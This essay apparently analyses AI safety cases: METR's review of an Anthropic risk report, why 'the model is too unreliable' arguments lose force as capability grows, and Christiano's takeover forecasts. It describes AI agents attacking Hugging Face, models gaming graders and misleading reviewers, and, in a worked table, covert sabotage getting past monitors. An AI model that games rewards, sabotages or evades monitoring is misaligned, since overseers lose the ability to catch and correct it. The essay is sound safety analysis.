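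A reader can consistently accept a report's conclusion while rejecting most of the argument for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR initially thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was high, and that Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 90% of the time if the risk was low and 80% of the time if it was high. That verdict would then reduce METR's estimate only from 10% to 9%. A reader who thinks the risk is low after reading such a report already thought so, for other reasons. METR's main reason was that the models weren't capable enough.

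Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

### Why an argument from weakness expires

Some arguments for safety hold or get stronger as a model improves. For example, a backup that no agent can reach protects the data however capable the agent is. But the argument that a model is too careless to succeed weakens with every improvement, and for long plans it can fail abruptly.

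Suppose a harmful plan takes 50 steps, one failed step ruins it, and monitors catch one failed attempt in ten. AI instances keep trying until an attempt succeeds or people catch one and block the rest.

| Chance of failing each step | An attempt succeeds | Some attempt succeeds before people catch one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 45% |
| 2.5% | 28% | 80% |
| 1.25% | 53% | 92% |

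The monitors are equally good at catching failed attempts in every row. In the first row, they stop almost every series of attempts because the instances fail so often. After the error rate has halved three times, they stop fewer than one in ten. Better monitors help, but even if they caught half of all failed attempts, the figure in the last column would still rise from 1% to 70%.

Real agents often recover from mistakes, and real monitors may catch an attempt that is succeeding, so the numbers only illustrate the pattern. The pattern still matters for Anthropic's case. Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones. This is true while attempts often fail. Anthropic also bases its moderate confidence in monitoring on the model's poor performance at covert tasks, and uses the same weakness to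 conclude that the audit would have exposed a hidden aim. A model that learned to be careful would therefore weaken both arguments.

### How fast capability is growing

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

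The pace may be increasing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

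A few weeks after the index figures appeared to show agents nearing the performance of professionals, the research group Epoch AI published much less favorable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

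The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually has a clear brief and a finished product, while much of Epoch's work is deciding what is worth finding out. Work can also average 82% without ever meeting the standard, if something important is missing each time. Even on the index, Fable 5.2 fell short on almost six projects in ten.

Neither test measures stealth. One obvious mistake may expose a saboteur and end the whole attempt, while a freelancer who hands in bad work loses a fee. The rise from about 0% to 3.8% on SHADE-Arena is more relevant to the safeguard, but it covers only one step between models.

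It is also getting harder to tell when unreliability has stopped being a safeguard. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded from other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming stronger and harder to measure. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the July attack, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

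An argument that a model is too weak to cause catastrophic harm needs a reliable upper limit on the model's abilities. When the model passes the hardest tests available, the company knows only that the limit is higher than those tests can measure.

### Strong in some places, weak in others

Epoch AI found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better human work. METR noticed similar problems in Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model had solved before but occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. These are weaknesses of judgement, which a long covert plan depends on heavily. An agent that can't tell which results in a report are important may also fail to work out which of a company's safeguards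 matter. This evidence suggests that the unreliability Anthropic counted as a safeguard was still present in late 2026.

Carefulness may also improve more slowly than other skills. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through long conversations and at performing an action at a chosen low rate. If that continued, unreliability would remain a safeguard for longer than a rising score on the Remote Labor Index might suggest.

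A model can do harm if it has the skills that particular harm requires, even if it is unreliable at other tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at breaking into computers. The attack was pointless because they had a false belief about the grader, but it was still harmful. Unreliability is a safeguard only if the model is weak at a step the harm requires, and an average over many tasks can't show that.

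Counting unreliability as a safeguard also assumes that a model will seldom have a harmful aim and a good opportunity to act on it at the same time. Anthropic expects this to be rare but possible. It concedes that models may tend to form harmful aims in situations that offer such opportunities, as in Mallen's example of an instance with a very large task.

Uneven reliability most weakens the protection that comes from distrusting a model. People decide how closely to check a model from the work they have seen it do, and most of that work is in areas where it does well. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where results are hard to check. He found that separate copies of a model, acting as reviewers, gave a fair picture of its work in simple cases. In harder cases, misleading write-ups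 sometimes convinced them, and they could rate a run that had cheated above an honest one that had achieved more. If he is right, staff will stop checking, and so lose the safeguard, while the model is still unreliable.

### Accidents or takeover?

Hägele and colleagues expect failures to look more like industrial accidents, because they found that models' errors vary more as their reasoning gets longer and that it is hard to get models to pursue a goal consistently. On this view, carelessness will persist, or even grow, as people give models longer and harder tasks, so it could go on protecting people from deliberate takeover for some time.

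Paul Christiano, who described the "correlated automation failure" in 2019 and had recently joined OpenAI's board, took a much darker view in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

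According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), his reason is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Instances don't need to carry an aim from one context to the next for this to happen, because each task has its own score and every instance has the same trained tendency to pursue it. Such a system could look erratic from task to task because the scores differ, even though it always pursues the same kind of goal. It becomes dangerous if the surest way to get a high score is to control the person or system that awards it.

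Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives his three-year estimate as near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if development doesn't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require such a system, these estimates together imply that he thinks a takeover would follow in about 30% of the cases where one exists. These are one expert's judgements, not calculations from data, but they show that he doesn't expect AI systems' carelessness to protect people for long.

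The views of the two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest. Hägele and colleagues also recommend more attention to reward hacking, which is at the root of Christiano's worry. The two sides disagree about how soon systems will pursue high scores competently over long periods, and how much damage the scattered mistakes will do in the meantime.

### What would count against each view

If the accident view is right, strong models that fail at long tasks will keep failing in different ways. The view would lose support if repeated runs of newer models increasingly made the same harmful choice, or if models became much better at recognizing when they could act unseen. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein named a related warning sign, coherence increasing with intelligence. The July attack is already some evidence against the accident view, because most of the agents in contact with one another made the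 same harmful choice. But because they were in contact, they were not separate runs.

Christiano's view would lose support if cheating on work that people find hard to check became rare and stayed rare over many generations of models. A decline in the next year or two would be weaker evidence, because he already expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to work for the next few generations. The decline would also have to appear in tests with planted shortcuts, like Efroni's, to rule out the possibility that models had only become better at hiding their cheating. The July agents also offer some evidence against his view, since they made little effort to hide from people and abandoned much of what they had started.

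Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance in a year expects no takeover nine times out of ten, so a 2027 without one would hardly distinguish Christiano from a sceptic who puts the chance at 1%. Three years without a takeover would be more informative. They would roughly halve the odds favouring his 50% estimate over a sceptic's 5%, provided that the companies had not meanwhile taken the steps on which his estimate depends.
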